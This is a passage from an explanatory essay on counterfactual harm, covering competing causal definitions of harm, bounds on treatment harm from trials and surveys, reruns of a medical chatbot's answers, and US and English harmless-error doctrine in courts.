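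Richens and colleagues also think that a definition of harm based on actual causation identifies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer sees a soldier drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so on this definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

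But the basic formula of Richens and colleagues has the opposite problem. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, the formula gives a harm of zero. They deal with this by calculating harm along particular causal paths, here by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. But if Alice shoots Bob to spare him a slow death by torture at Eve's hands, they let Eve's behaviour change and conclude that Alice did not harm him. The assessor therefore has to choose the causal paths as well as the default.

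The two approaches also differ in how easy they are to use. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete. Richens and colleagues add that this definition can't handle their aripiprazole model, in which the dose and the outcome are continuous.

### Adding up harm across people

The simplest way to measure harm to a population is to add up the expected harm to each person, as Richens and colleagues do. This sum can give a different answer from a sum of utilities. In a standard example, a hospital could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Total utility seems to favour killing him. But if the default is that all six people continue as they were, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so the sum of harms favours leaving him alone.

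Beckers and colleagues think a plain sum often fails to match people's judgments, partly because people do not treat probabilities at face value. They therefore allow a weight for each probability:

Weighted expected harm = Σ w(P(c)) × QH(c)

Here c is one possible set of circumstances, P(c) is its probability, and w turns that probability into a weight between 0 and 1.

In one example, a driverless car can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that risk. A quick, safe trip is worth 1, a slow, safe one 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. Both expected utility and unweighted expected harm favour the slower speed, but most people want the faster one. If the weighting function w gives the tiny risk of a crash a weight of zero, the slower speed does more harm, because it wastes the passenger's time.

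This is a poor guide for a manufacturer, though it may describe how people think. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers have to consider the weights people should use as well as those they do use. They also note that people can give small risks too much weight. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result.

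Probability weights also offer an answer to a puzzle from Norcross, who compares three events:

- A: one person dies prematurely.
- B: five million people have moderate headaches.
- C: five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Norcross argues that most people make three judgments that form a circle. They think one death is worse than any number of headaches. They also think five million headaches are worse than five million people each taking a small risk of death, since they would let that many people drive to a pharmacy for headache pills despite the risk of a crash. Yet they think those small risks are worse than one death when the risks come from poisonous gas spreading through a city.

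Beckers and colleagues reply that C is not the same event in both comparisons. People have driven many times without dying, so they treat the risk of driving as zero, but they give the gas too much weight because it is new and frightening. This explains how people can make all three judgments, but it doesn't justify them, because the drive to the pharmacy and the gas would each kill about five people.

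A plain sum also leaves out who suffers the harm. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. The assessor adds up everyone's harm, then adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a threshold β.

Suppose an AI tool harms 1,000 of 100,000 patients by one unit each, and all 1,000 belong to a listed group of 10,000. The average harm is 0.1 in the group and 0.01 overall. If β is 0.05 and α is 10,000, the total rises from 1,000 to 11,000. If the harm were spread evenly across all patients, the total would stay at 1,000.

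The penalty protects only the groups on the list, and it can favor a tool that does more harm to everyone else. Suppose a second tool harms the same 1,000 patients and 5,000 people outside the group. The overall average rises to 0.06, which is close enough to the group's 0.1 to avoid the penalty. The second tool then looks better than the first because its total is 6,000, although it harms six times as many people and helps nobody in the group.

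## What data can show about outcomes that did not happen

To calculate harm, an assessor has to know which people would have done better otherwise. In the example of Treatments 1 and 2, this came from the model's assumption that allergy to Treatment 2 was unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated. A hospital would have to learn it from data, and even a perfect randomised trial would not show it.

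A trial randomly assigns patients to treatment or no treatment, so the two groups start out alike and a large difference in survival must come from the treatment. But each patient is in only one group, so the trial shows how many patients survive with the treatment and how many survive without it, but not whether the same patients would survive either way.

### The range a trial leaves open

Let p0 be the share of patients who survive without the treatment and p1 the share who survive with it. Let h be the share whom the treatment harms, meaning those who would survive without it and die with it. Every patient belongs in one of four cells:

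| | Survive with treatment | Die with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive without treatment | p0 − h | h | p0 |
| Die without treatment | p1 − p0 + h | 1 − p1 − h | 1 − p0 |
| Total | p1 | 1 − p1 | 1 |

The trial gives us the totals but not h. We can still rule out some values, because no cell can be negative. The top row requires h to be at least 0 and at most p0. The bottom row requires it to be at least p0 − p1 and at most 1 − p1. Together:

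max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

Suppose half of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with the treatment, as with Treatment 2. Then h lies between 0 and 20%. The trial can't distinguish a treatment that harms nobody from one that harms 10% of patients. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates of p0 and p1 more precise, but it wouldn't narrow this range.

In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading did. The two detection rates alone can't show how many of the cancers that standard reading would have found AI-supported reading missed, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. Missing all of them is implausible, but only because of what people know about tumours and radiologists.

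Families and courts ask how likely it is that a patient who died on the treatment would have lived without it. The range is even wider for this probability, which equals h divided by 1 − p1, the share of patients who die on the treatment. If 50% survive without the treatment and 80% survive with it, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

A trial can show more when the treatment made outcomes worse on average. If 80% of patients survive without the treatment and 50% survive with it, then at least 30 of every 50 deaths among treated patients would not have happened without it. The chance that the treatment caused a given death in that group is therefore between 60% and 100%.

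### Dividing patients into groups

Data on the patients themselves can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the tightest possible limits by applying the formula to each group of patients with the same known characteristics and then averaging. In this invented example, half of the patients have mild disease and half have severe disease:

| Patients | Survive without treatment | Survive with treatment | Share harmed |
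|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Severe disease | 10% | 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 80% | 5% to 15% |

Without the division, the share of all patients harmed by the treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. With it, the trial proves that the treatment harms at least 5% of patients, because those with mild disease do worse on it. When the overall average improves, a trial can prove such harm only if some recognisable group does worse.

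Kallus tried this on data from a French experiment with three kinds of help for unemployed people: standard benefits, public job counselling and private job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed by that move was zero when calculated without personal characteristics, but including them raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The move must therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time.

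Once a hospital gives each group the option that works better for it, the lower limit returns to zero. In the invented example, doctors would stop treating mild disease, and the trial could no longer prove that anybody was getting the wrong option, although some people probably still would be. Kallus shows that data of this kind can determine the exact share harmed only if, in practically every group where the choice of option matters, the outcome of one of the two options is certain.

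Researchers can also narrow the range by making assumptions. If a treatment never makes anyone worse off, h is zero and the share who benefit is p1 − p0. Kallus remarks that earlier work that assumed a known limit on harm, possibly zero, assumed away what he was trying to measure. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* discusses a milder assumption, that people who do well under one option also tend to do well under the other, since healthier patients have an advantage either way. In the 50% and 80% example, this would cap the harm at 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The assumption is often plausible, but no trial can check it, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person.

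### What patients' own choices add

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) combines a trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves. In its simplest example, 10% of patients die in each arm of a drug trial. With those results, the drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A survey then finds that all the patients who chose whether to take the drug survived. The drug must affect some people, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose.

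In their main example, 49% of patients in a drug trial survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. The figures are the same for men and women, so based on the trial alone, the drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 21% of each sex. After the drug is approved, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% survive whether they take the drug or avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

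For every 100 men, the reasoning goes like this:

1. 70 choose the drug, and 49 of them survive. The other 30 avoid it, and 21 of them survive.
2. According to the trial, 49 would survive if all 100 took the drug. The men who chose it already account for all 49, so none of the 30 who avoided it would have survived on it.
3. The drug would therefore have killed the 21 men who avoided it and lived.
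4. According to the trial, 21 would survive if nobody took the drug. The men who avoided it account for all 21, so the 49 survivors who took it would have died without it.

The drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%. For women, the same steps show that everyone who avoided the drug would have survived on it and that nobody who chose it would have survived without it, so the drug harms no women.

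These figures can also test the assumption that the treatment never harms anyone. If that were true, survival among people who choose for themselves would lie between survival with nobody treated and survival with everybody treated. Survival among men who chose for themselves was 70%, well above the range of 21% to 49%, so the assumption is false.

Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the general limits behind this method and shows why a person's own history matters. In its example, Mr B has survived a disease without taking a drug and wonders whether to start taking it for pain. Only 2 of 1,000 users in a survey died, but those users chose the drug and Mr B did not, so their death rate may not apply to him. He needs to know how likely it is that someone who survived without the drug would have died with it.

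All of this assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, and that a person who chooses a drug would have had the same outcome if a trial had assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think the first is even less believable. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, yet the patients in the two halves differed from the start, and outcomes on lumiracoxib differed between the halves. Since patients can differ this much within one study, a trial and a market survey are unlikely to cover the same kind of people.

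### Whether this harm should guide decisions

Mueller and Pearl argue that a 21% chance of dying because of the drug is a serious concern for a man, and that his doctor should know about it before recommending the drug. They add that if researchers found a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, and doctors did not give those men the drug, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". They imagine a doctor who knows nothing about a patient except that he is a man, and who will treat him only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. The chance of benefit (49%) is less than three times the chance of harm (21%), so the doctor withholds the drug. If every doctor did this, 21% of men would survive instead of 49%.

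That is a good reason not to penalise harm when patients can't be told apart, but it is not a reason against looking for a marker that would distinguish them. Dawid and Senn's own method is to choose the option with the better average result for patients like the one being treated, so it would use a marker as soon as someone found one.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the men at risk in this example are exactly those who would avoid the drug if the choice were theirs. Of those men, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. A doctor could ask a patient what he would prefer. The exact figures are possible only because the patients in the example are, in the paper's words, "exceptionally adept" at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them.

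They also prove that whenever data from a trial and a survey together show that a treatment makes somebody worse off, the same data show interventionist harm. That is, either the people who would choose the treatment or those who would avoid it do worse on average with it. An investigator can therefore detect the harm by comparing averages, without assuming that each patient has a fixed outcome under both options.

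The proof covers harm that the data can establish, but a regulator may also worry about harm that the data can't rule out, such as the possible 20% in the first example. How much that matters depends on how heavily the regulator weighs harm against benefit. If a treatment harms a share h of patients, it benefits a share p1 − p0 + h. When survival rises from 50% to 80% and each harm counts as much as two benefits, the net score is 0.3 + h − 2h, or 0.3 − h. This is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the treatment is worth using for any possible value of h. If each harm counts as much as three benefits, the score can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, and the trial data can't determine whether the treatment is worth using.

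Koch and colleagues identify exactly which goals avoid this problem. Data can determine a goal's expected value in every population if and only if the goal is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome of each option. An extra penalty for killing someone who would have lived is not such a sum, because it depends on two outcomes at once. With only two options, any goal that is such a sum recommends the same choices as some ordinary utility function. A hospital choosing between two treatments therefore can't have a special concern for counterfactual harm that both changes its decisions and is always measurable, though a hospital choosing among three or more sometimes can.

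### Comparisons that run in a circle

With more than two options, comparing them two at a time can also fail to produce a consistent ranking. In the tuberculosis example from *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, all three options average 3.5 on a scale from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), but one option comes out better than a second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

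| Switch | Patients better off | Patients worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

The ranges again come from not knowing which patients would have had which outcome under the other treatment. The first switch harms patients who would have had outcome 4 untreated but get outcome 2, a highly drug-resistant infection, on strong antibiotics. Half of all patients get that infection. If that half includes everyone who would have died untreated, a sixth of all patients are better off and a third are worse off. If it includes none of them, half of all patients are worse off. Wherever the true figures fall within the ranges, each switch helps at least as many patients as it harms, so the circle would remain even with better data.

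The circle disappears when we measure how much each patient gains or loses. If the ranks serve as utilities, the three options have equal averages, so the total gain from any switch equals the total loss and the options tie. But if the hospital then gives losses any extra weight, switching between any two options looks bad in either direction. The hospital would keep whichever option it was already using, which is consistent but gives no reason to prefer that option.

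Using ranks as utilities is also arbitrary, since it treats sparing a patient some nausea as equal to leaving them with a resistant infection instead of dead. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* gives two other sets of values. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, with an average of 6. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment is best, with an average of about 6.7. Suitable values could put the three options in any order. Comparing averages never ranks the options in a circle, but somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is.

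Koch and colleagues reply that a doctor who can choose any of the three options should compare them all at once, not two at a time. This guarantees a consistent ranking, although the order of two options can then depend on the third. The example is only a weak objection to the formula of Richens and colleagues, which measures the size of each loss against a single default.

### Whether there is always a fact to find

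Dawid and Senn object more fundamentally to the idea that a patient has a fixed outcome under each option, one seen and one unseen. They think this makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future. Otherwise, there may be no fixed unseen outcome for better data to reveal.

Peet and Pitcovski argue that chance creates a dilemma for the CCA. If physical processes are chancy, many different futures could have followed had an event not occurred, including some absurdly good and some absurdly bad ones. The event's effect then has no definite value and could be anything from disastrous to highly beneficial. Excluding freak possibilities avoids this problem, but the theory then gives the wrong verdict in some cases where something freakish did happen.

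Wingårdh's claim that most ordinary cases have no definite answer is just as much of a problem for investigators. If the tool had marked the missed tumour, the mark might have been bright or faint, and the radiologist might have been more or less tired on reaching the scan. In some of these versions the radiologist looks again and finds the tumour, and in others not. Nothing about the actual reading determines which version would have happened. An investigator could still show the scan, with a typical mark, to twenty radiologists. If seventeen found the tumour, "about 85%" would be a sensible answer to whether the original radiologist would have found it, even if neither "yes" nor "no" would be justified.

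*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows that the source of uncertainty can change a decision. In the paper's game, switching guns lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. The paper compares this with switching between two snakebite antidotes, where the first fails in the 1/6 of people who have one genetic condition and the second fails in the 1/7 who have another, unrelated condition. The death rates are the same as in the game, but switching antidotes would kill particular people, about 12% of the population, whom the first would have saved. Switching guns puts no particular person in danger, because the cylinder is spun again each time.

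They therefore suggest working out each person's chance of survival under each option before applying any extra weight for harm. In the game, everyone's chance improves, so nobody counts as harmed. Koch and colleagues object that this approach generally leads to the same choice between two options as an ordinary utility function, so the special concern about harm disappears. Losing that concern seems right for roulette, since the switch has no victims. Real diseases usually mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of a headache pill that never works on migraines and sometimes works on other headaches.

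Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, looks for a middle way between Pearl, who adds hidden variables until every outcome is determined, and Dawid, who thinks counterfactuals are meaningless where no such variables exist. Beckers holds that if a model includes every real cause and the outcome is still chancy, a counterfactual has a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. The remaining variation is then pure chance, so the outcomes under the two options are independent. Few medical models could be said to include every cause. Beckers thinks this condition is more realistic for systems that people have built, including AI systems.

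### Running a language model again

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest at home, and the patient dies of a heart attack that night. An investigator reruns the same conversation 200 times on the same version of the model, and in 190 runs it tells the patient to go to hospital.

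Running a model repeatedly on the same input can show whether its errors are concentrated in particular conversations or occur by chance across all of them. Suppose a chatbot, run once per patient, gives wrong advice to 100 of 1,000 patients. It may fail on every run for those 100 conversations, or on about one run in ten for all 1,000. Ten or twenty runs per patient would distinguish the two cases. In the first case, engineers should look for what the 100 conversations have in common. In the second, they could run the model several times and use the most frequent answer.

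Repeated runs also help when a developer changes the model. Suppose an update raises the share of correct answers to the chest-pain conversation from 90% to 95%. The random draws in the two versions are independent, so the old version would be right and the new one wrong in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of pairs of runs. But the update gives every patient who asks this a better chance of a correct answer, and there is no particular patient whom the old version would have saved. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the update harms 4.5% of these patients.

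An engineer could save the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, and run the other version with the same seed. This gives a single definite answer, but the two versions can turn the same draws into different words, so there is no more reason to think this run shows what would have happened than any other run.

The 190 correct runs put the chance of correct advice at 95%, but the patient's chance of living also depended on going to hospital and on the treatment working. Suppose 80% of patients who get the correct advice go to hospital, and treatment there would save half of those who would otherwise have died. Then another run would have given the patient a 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 38% chance of survival. If the baseline is a correct answer instead of another run, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The hospital can use either number to decide whether the chatbot needs fixing, or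 to estimate how many lives a fix would save across many patients.

Neither number shows that this patient would have lived or measures what a patient actually lost. Someone who got the same wrong advice faced much the same risk when the answer appeared, but came to no harm if they went to hospital anyway and recovered. Whether a 40% chance of survival is enough for compensation depends on the standard of proof and whether the law treats a lost chance as a loss.

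## How courts decide whether an error affected the result

Most legal errors in a criminal trial do not lead to a new trial by themselves, so appeal judges have to decide whether the error affected the result. An investigator can rerun a chatbot conversation 200 times, but judges cannot rerun a trial with the same jury and the error removed. In some cases the defendant has to show prejudice, meaning that the error affected the result to the degree the law requires. In others the prosecution has to show that the error was harmless.

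The main US tests differ in who has to persuade the court and in how likely a different result must be. Suppose a jury convicts a man of burglary after an error at his trial, and there was a 30% chance that it would have acquitted him without the error. Courts don't attach numbers to these tests, but applying the same figure to each makes the differences easier to see.

### Who has to prove what

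In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants who blame their own lawyers must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that, but for the lawyer's errors, there is a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different. This is the but-for test with a lower standard of proof. A different result must be likely enough to undermine confidence in the verdict, but it doesn't have to be more likely than not. A 30% chance would probably be enough.

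The Court put the burden on defendants because the government can't prevent defence lawyers' mistakes. It also told judges to assume that jurors follow the law. So if a third of the man's 30% chance came from jurors who might have let him off out of sympathy, a court should count only the remaining 20 percentage points.

Much the same test applies when prosecutors withhold evidence that would have helped the defence. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this violates the Constitution only if the evidence is "material", meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) requires judges to consider all the withheld items together. *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (Wetmore, 2026) explains that a court that finds the evidence material does not then ask whether withholding it was harmless,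 because it has already found a likely effect. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Bagley*, would have made the prosecution prove that withholding the evidence was harmless. Under that rule, even a small chance of acquittal could have been enough for a new trial.

Prosecutors do have that burden under *Chapman v. California* (1967), which covers most other violations of a defendant's constitutional rights. Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale, on trial for murdering a bartender, chose not to testify, and the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury to hold their silence against them. California's highest court upheld the convictions, calling the evidence against Teale overwhelming. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, holding that whoever benefits from a constitutional error must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict. No prosecutor could prove that if the defendant would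 have had a 30% chance of acquittal without the error.

Errors that break an ordinary rule of procedure or evidence fall under an older and more lenient test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). The government had charged 32 people with a single conspiracy to obtain housing loans by fraud, but the evidence showed at least eight separate ones. *Kotteakos* requires a new trial unless the judges can say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the judgment. They probably could not say so if the defendant would have had a 30% chance of acquittal without the error.

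The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, acknowledged that it had worded the *Kotteakos* test inconsistently. In some cases it had apparently looked for a high probability that the error had a substantial effect, and in others for fair assurance that the error did not have one. With a 30% chance of acquittal, the man would lose under the first wording and probably win under the second.

The remaining test, plain error, applies to defendants who did not object at trial. Under *United States v. Olano* (1993), the defendant must show that the error was obvious and that it affected "substantial rights", which later decisions usually take to mean a reasonable probability of a different result. Even then, the court should correct the error only if it seriously damages the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings.

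| Test | Who has to persuade the court | What they have to show | Result with a 30% chance of acquittal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strickland* (poor defence lawyer) | Defendant | Reasonable probability of a different result | Probably a new trial |
| *Bagley* and *Kyles* (withheld evidence) | Defendant | The same | Probably a new trial |
| *Chapman* (constitutional error) | Prosecution | Beyond a reasonable doubt, the error did not contribute to the verdict | New trial |
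| *Kotteakos* (other errors) | Prosecution | Fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict | Probably a new trial |
| *Olano* (no objection at trial) | Defendant | Obvious error, reasonable probability of a different result, and serious damage to the proceedings | Uncertain |
| But-for test at more than 50% | Defendant | A different result was more likely than not | Conviction stands |

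If the chance of acquittal were 3%, the man would probably lose under every test except perhaps *Chapman*.

The same mistake, with the same influence on the jury, can also fall under different tests depending on the stage of the case and whether the defence lawyer objected. If a prosecutor comments on a defendant's silence and the defence lawyer objects, *Chapman* applies on appeal. If the lawyer doesn't object, the defendant has to meet the plain-error test or argue under *Strickland* that a competent lawyer would have objected. A state prisoner who has lost on appeal and then asks a federal court for release gets the *Kotteakos* test, because the Supreme Court decided in *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993) that reopening old state convictions needs a stronger reason.

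### Contributing to the verdict and proving guilt anyway

Suppose a jury hears a confession that the police obtained illegally. The prosecution also has a clear video of the crime. The jurors convict because of the confession and barely discuss the video, but if they had never heard the confession, they would have watched the video closely and convicted anyway.

The confession contributed to this verdict, but removing it would not have changed the result. Courts deal with this kind of case, called preemption, in two ways.

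In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the jury's actual verdict was "surely unattributable" to the error. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), it asked instead whether a rational jury would clearly have convicted without the error. The trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from deciding whether false statements on Neder's tax returns were important enough to count as a crime. Neder had left out more than $5 million of income, so the Court was sure that any rational jury would have found the statements important enough, and it upheld the tax convictions. In the confession case, the defendant gets a new trial under the *Sullivan* standard, but the conviction stands under *Neder*.

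Edwards (2024) argues in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors* that judges can't avoid imagining an error-free trial, even if they only want to know whether the error influenced the jury. That is right, but they can imagine it in two ways. Suppose jurors relied on a wrongly admitted confession to convict, and did not rely on a video that would also have convinced them. Under the but-for test, judges remove the confession, and the jurors turn to the video and convict. Under the definition of actual causation that Beckers and colleagues use, judges can remove the confession while holding fixed the fact that the jurors did not rely on the video. The jurors then do not convict, so the confession caused the verdict.

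The best argument for asking whether an error contributed to the verdict is that the Constitution leaves decisions about guilt to juries. A trial judge can't order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence, and an appeal judge who upholds a conviction because another jury would have convicted comes close to doing so. In *Kotteakos*, the U.S. Supreme Court said an appeal court should not determine guilt or speculate about whether a new jury would convict.

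However, a new trial requires victims to testify again, and witnesses may have died or forgotten what they saw. These burdens are hard to justify if the video makes the outcome certain. Courts also can't easily find out what the jurors relied on, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations.

Courts often mix the question of whether an error contributed to the result with the question of whether the result would have been different without it. The *Chapman* decision sets a test of whether the error contributed to the verdict, but then supports its conclusion by noting that fair-minded jurors might well have acquitted without the prosecutor's comments. In 2012 the Supreme Court heard *Vasquez v. United States*, which depended on the difference between the two questions. According to Edwards, several justices doubted that the questions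 differed, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding it.

The choice of test seems to affect how often courts find an error harmless. In a study by Jason Solomon that Edwards cites, federal appeal courts found the error harmless 93% of the time when they considered whether the defendant would have been convicted anyway, and 47% when they considered the error's influence on the trial. Judges may have chosen the first approach more often in cases with strong evidence, so the test may not explain the whole gap.

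Two errors at the same trial can each look harmless on their own, as happened with the two screening tools. Many courts avoid this problem by considering the errors together, under a doctrine called cumulative error.

### When the result is a decision to plead guilty

Most US criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so there is often no verdict for an error to change. In *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985), the Supreme Court adapted the *Strickland* test to defendants whose lawyers gave them bad advice about pleading guilty. These defendants must show a reasonable probability that, with good advice, they would have refused to plead guilty and gone to trial. Hill's lawyer had misinformed him about how soon he could get parole. Hill lost because he never said that the right information would have changed his plea.

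Whether an error affected the result can depend on which result the court examines. Jae Lee had lived in the United States since he was 13 but was not a citizen. He pleaded guilty to a drug charge after his lawyer wrongly assured him that he would not be deported. The evidence against him was strong, and the lower courts thought he would have lost at trial anyway. In *Lee v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the relevant result was his decision to plead guilty. He cared more about staying in the country than about the length of a prison sentence, so even a tiny chance of acquittal could have been worth taking.

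In a hypothetical case, a defendant like Lee would have had a 2% chance of acquittal at trial but an 80% chance of rejecting the plea if he had known the truth. The bad advice almost certainly didn't affect whether he was convicted, but it probably kept him from going to trial.

Prejudice of this kind differs from harm under the CCA. A trial would probably have ended with Lee convicted, deported and serving a longer sentence, so the bad advice probably left him no worse off overall. But it deprived him of the chance to make an informed choice about a risk that mattered a great deal to him.

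A defendant could easily claim afterwards that he would have gone to trial, so the Court told judges to look for evidence from the time of the plea. At the plea hearing, the judge asked Lee whether the possibility of deportation affected his decision, and Lee said it did. His lawyer then told him the question was a standard warning.

### Errors that lead to reversal without proof of an effect

A court orders a new trial for a structural error without asking whether the error affected the result, as long as the defendant objected to it and raised it on direct appeal. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for treating an error as structural.

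- The right protects something other than a correct verdict. Defendants may represent themselves, although this usually makes a conviction more likely. A judge who forces a lawyer on a defendant may improve his chances, but has still taken away a choice that was his to make.
- The effect is too hard to measure. If a judge wrongly stops a defendant from hiring the lawyer he wants, nobody can say how the trial would have gone with that lawyer.
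- The error always makes the trial fundamentally unfair. One example is trying a defendant who can't afford a lawyer without giving him one. Another is failing to tell the jury that it must be sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

A test based on outcomes can't protect rights of the first kind. It would likewise miss the wrong done to the loan applicant who received a false reason for a refusal that was certain anyway.

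The second reason is the difficulty of proof, not the importance of the right. Under *Chapman*, the prosecution would almost always fail to prove that losing a chosen lawyer made no difference, so the Court saw little reason to let it try.

*Sullivan* is an example of the third. The judge had given the jury a faulty explanation of reasonable doubt, so the jurors never validly found the defendant guilty by the required standard. An appeal court therefore had no proper verdict to check for the error's effect.

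Structural error also covers a biased judge on an appeal court with several members. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing even though the judge's vote had not decided the case. A but-for test that only counted votes would miss any influence the judge had on colleagues during their discussions.

Kentel Weaver himself did not benefit from the doctrine. He was 16 when police linked him to a fatal shooting in Boston. During two days of jury selection at his murder trial, potential jurors filled the courtroom, so court officers kept out the public, including his mother and her minister. Excluding the public without good reason is a structural error, but Weaver's lawyer didn't object. Weaver first raised the issue years later, arguing that his lawyer had failed him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he therefore had to show either a reasonable probability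 of a different verdict or a fundamentally unfair trial, and that he had shown neither.

The Court reasoned that a judge can open the doors if a lawyer objects at once, but a new trial years later is expensive and uncertain. The result is still hard on the defendant. Because his lawyer didn't object, he has to prove that the error had an effect, even though the Court treats this error as structural partly because its effects are so hard to prove.

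### The English rule on public decisions

Courts in England and Wales apply a test of this kind in judicial review, where they examine whether a public body acted lawfully. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court may still grant a remedy for reasons of exceptional public interest.

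Suppose a council closes a library without consulting residents as the law requires. If a consultation would have had a 30% chance of saving the library, the library was 70% likely to close anyway. That is probably not "highly likely", so the residents could still win. If the council had no money to run the library and no power to raise any, the residents would probably lose.

Before 2015, English courts generally refused a remedy on this ground only if the same outcome was inevitable. The new rule makes it easier for public bodies to keep decisions they made unlawfully, although it is still harder to satisfy than a more-likely-than-not test. It also requires judges to predict what officials would have decided, which can lead them to make the decision themselves. In *John v Rees* (1970), the judge Robert Megarry warned about relying on such predictions, because the law is full of "open and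 shut cases which, somehow, were not".

### How well judges make these predictions

There is good reason to doubt that judges can reliably tell which errors affected the result. In *Brecht*, six courts in turn considered whether a prosecutor's improper use of the defendant's silence was harmless, and each disagreed with the one before. The last, the Supreme Court, split five to four. Solomon found that fewer than 20% of the harmless-error analyses in 263 published federal appeal decisions used any stated test for harm.

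Other evidence comes from comparing judges with juries. In an American study published in 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided 3,567 criminal cases that juries heard. Excluding hung juries, the judges agreed with the jury in 78% of cases, would have convicted a defendant the jury acquitted in 19%, and would have acquitted a defendant the jury convicted in 3%. A later study by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found 75% agreement and a similar imbalance.

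The judges were giving their own verdicts, so Edwards goes too far in treating the disagreements as failed predictions, with error rates of 22% and 25%. A judge who would have convicted may still have expected the jury to acquit. But the imbalance suggests that appeal judges who use their own view of the evidence to infer what a jury would have done will tend to underestimate the chance of an acquittal. Appeal judges also know that the jury convicted, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

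DNA testing has shown that some people whose convictions survived harmless-error review were innocent. Wetmore cites Brandon Garrett's study of 200 people whom DNA evidence cleared. Among those with written court decisions, 32% had an error that a court called harmless. In 16%, the court accepted that the defendant's complaint was valid but upheld the conviction because it thought the error was harmless.

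One of the exonerated men was Ron Williamson, whom an Oklahoma jury convicted of murder in 1988. The appeal court found errors, including in the use of hair comparisons, but thought the other evidence against him outweighed them. That evidence included his account of a dream, which prosecutors called a confession. He spent 11 years on death row before DNA cleared him and identified the killer as Glenn Gore, who had testified for the prosecution at Williamson's trial.

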